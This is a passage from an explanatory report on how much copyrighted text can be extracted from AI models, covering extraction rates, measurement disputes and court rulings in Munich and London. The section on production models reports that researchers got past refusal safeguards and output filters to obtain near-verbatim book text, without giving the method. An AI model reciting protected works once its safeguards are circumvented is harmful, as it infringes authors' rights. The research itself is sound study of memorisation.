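| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
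| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

At the original threshold of 0.1%, about 96% of the Harry Potter book was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. The model also generated a nearly complete copy of the book from only its first few words. For most of the 200 books, however, less than 2% of the text was extractable.

Fame probably matters partly because websites and other books repeat passages from famous works. The seven largest models all memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain quotations that appear widely online. But fame does not explain why models differ on the same book. About 49% of *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with about 4% and 6% from DeepSeek and Qwen models of similar size. The developers' training choices must also matter, and some of them may not have trained on the full text.

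### Books in production models

Companies that sell access to their models usually add safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four such models in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They supplied only a short passage from the start of each book and measured how much of the rest the model returned, counting passages of at least 100 words that were nearly identical to the original and in the right order.

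The researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused the opening request until the researchers got past their safeguards, while Gemini and Grok complied at once. The researchers later had to work around Gemini's safeguards against reciting copyrighted text, and they chose settings for each model that avoided its output filters. The figures can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed and the researchers mostly reported the best run for each. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure may reflect a safeguard more than what the model had stored.

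Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 11 books still under copyright and two in the public domain from four models. They chose most of the books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily, but most experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. They did recover more than 94% of four books from Claude, including *1984* and *The Great Gatsby*. None of the models passed the opening test with *The Duchess War*, a romance novel, or with the control, a novel published after all four models' training data ended.

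Even a small percentage of a book can be thousands of words. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 returned was about 3,700. All four models date from 2025, so these figures do not show how much newer ones would return.

### How long a match has to be

Short matches often occur by chance. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested the language model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia articles from its training set and on newer articles it could not have seen. The model correctly predicted the next ten tokens for about 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the new ones. Roughly a quarter of the apparent copying at this length could therefore have been ordinary prediction. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and about 0.04%.

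*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested three leading models on 81 books and reported coverage of up to 85–90% of a book. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that this measure counts matches as short as five words, and recommends a minimum of 50 tokens, or about 37 words. In 24 of the study's 243 results, coverage was between 20% and 51% although no single output matched its passage for more than 20 words. The prompts also revealed some of the content, and the study did not apply its measure to books that the models could not have seen. Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine.

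Cooper is an author of the other three book studies described here, so this assessment is not neutral. But the Wikipedia comparison supports the objection to very short matches.

### Memorised text that nobody could extract

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues also looked for memorised text that a model would almost never output. They compared older books with newer ones by the same authors, and counted a passage in an older book as memorised if Llama 3.1 70B gave it a higher probability than any comparable passage in the newer book. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

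Much less of this text was practical to extract. For *The Da Vinci Code*, only 12.3% lay in passages that the model would almost certainly return word for word within 100,000 attempts. The least likely memorised passage had a probability of about 10⁻²¹ on each attempt. Being 95% sure of seeing such a passage at least once would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at 1,000 per second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe.

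These passages may not meet Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of memorisation, which requires that someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy. A probability of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens is equivalent to about 38% per token. That is high enough to suggest that the model has retained something about the passage, but not necessarily all of its wording.

### What the rates can and cannot show

None of these rates measures how much of a model's ordinary output is copied. The 95.8% for Claude is the share of one book that researchers recovered when they were trying to extract it. The 1.88% for Stable Diffusion is a share of generated pictures, but the prompts were captions from the training data. Somepalli and colleagues point out that these captions may cause more copying than other prompts, and that there is no standard sample of typical prompts for comparison.

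The 109 copied images account for more than 109 of the 175 million pictures, because Nasr and colleagues looked for captions that produced at least ten nearly identical pictures, and the same training image could account for many copies. They also chose captions of heavily duplicated images, so the rate does not apply to images that occur only once in the training data. For the same reason, results for Harry Potter do not show how much of an obscure novel a model has memorised.

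A low average extraction rate can also hide near-complete memorisation of individual books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found that only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection of nearly 200,000 books were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. If the books were equally long, this could mean that 0.6% of every book was extractable, or that about 1,200 books were extractable in full and the rest not at all. The second possibility would be well within the estimated storage capacity of a model this size. The true pattern is somewhere in between, with nearly all of *1984* memorised.

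### Two court rulings

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached different conclusions about whether particular models contained copies of protected works. In the Munich case, the German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA argued that ChatGPT returned large parts of them word for word in response to simple requests, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court found that the models contained the lyrics in a reproducible form, and that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and in their output, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). OpenAI appealed in December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). In September 2026, Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* listed the case as pending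 at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, but the High Court still had to decide whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. Wilkins (2025), in *[GB] High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, notes that the judge accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but ruled that a model that "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" is not one. This description is hard to reconcile with the near copies that researchers have obtained from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Getty's case does not depend on those near copies, because it argues that a model can be an infringing copy even if nobody made an actual copy (Tobitt,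 2025). Getty received permission to appeal on 16 December 2025 (Shepherd and Wedderburn, *Getty Images v Stability AI*), and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* listed the appeal as pending in May 2026.
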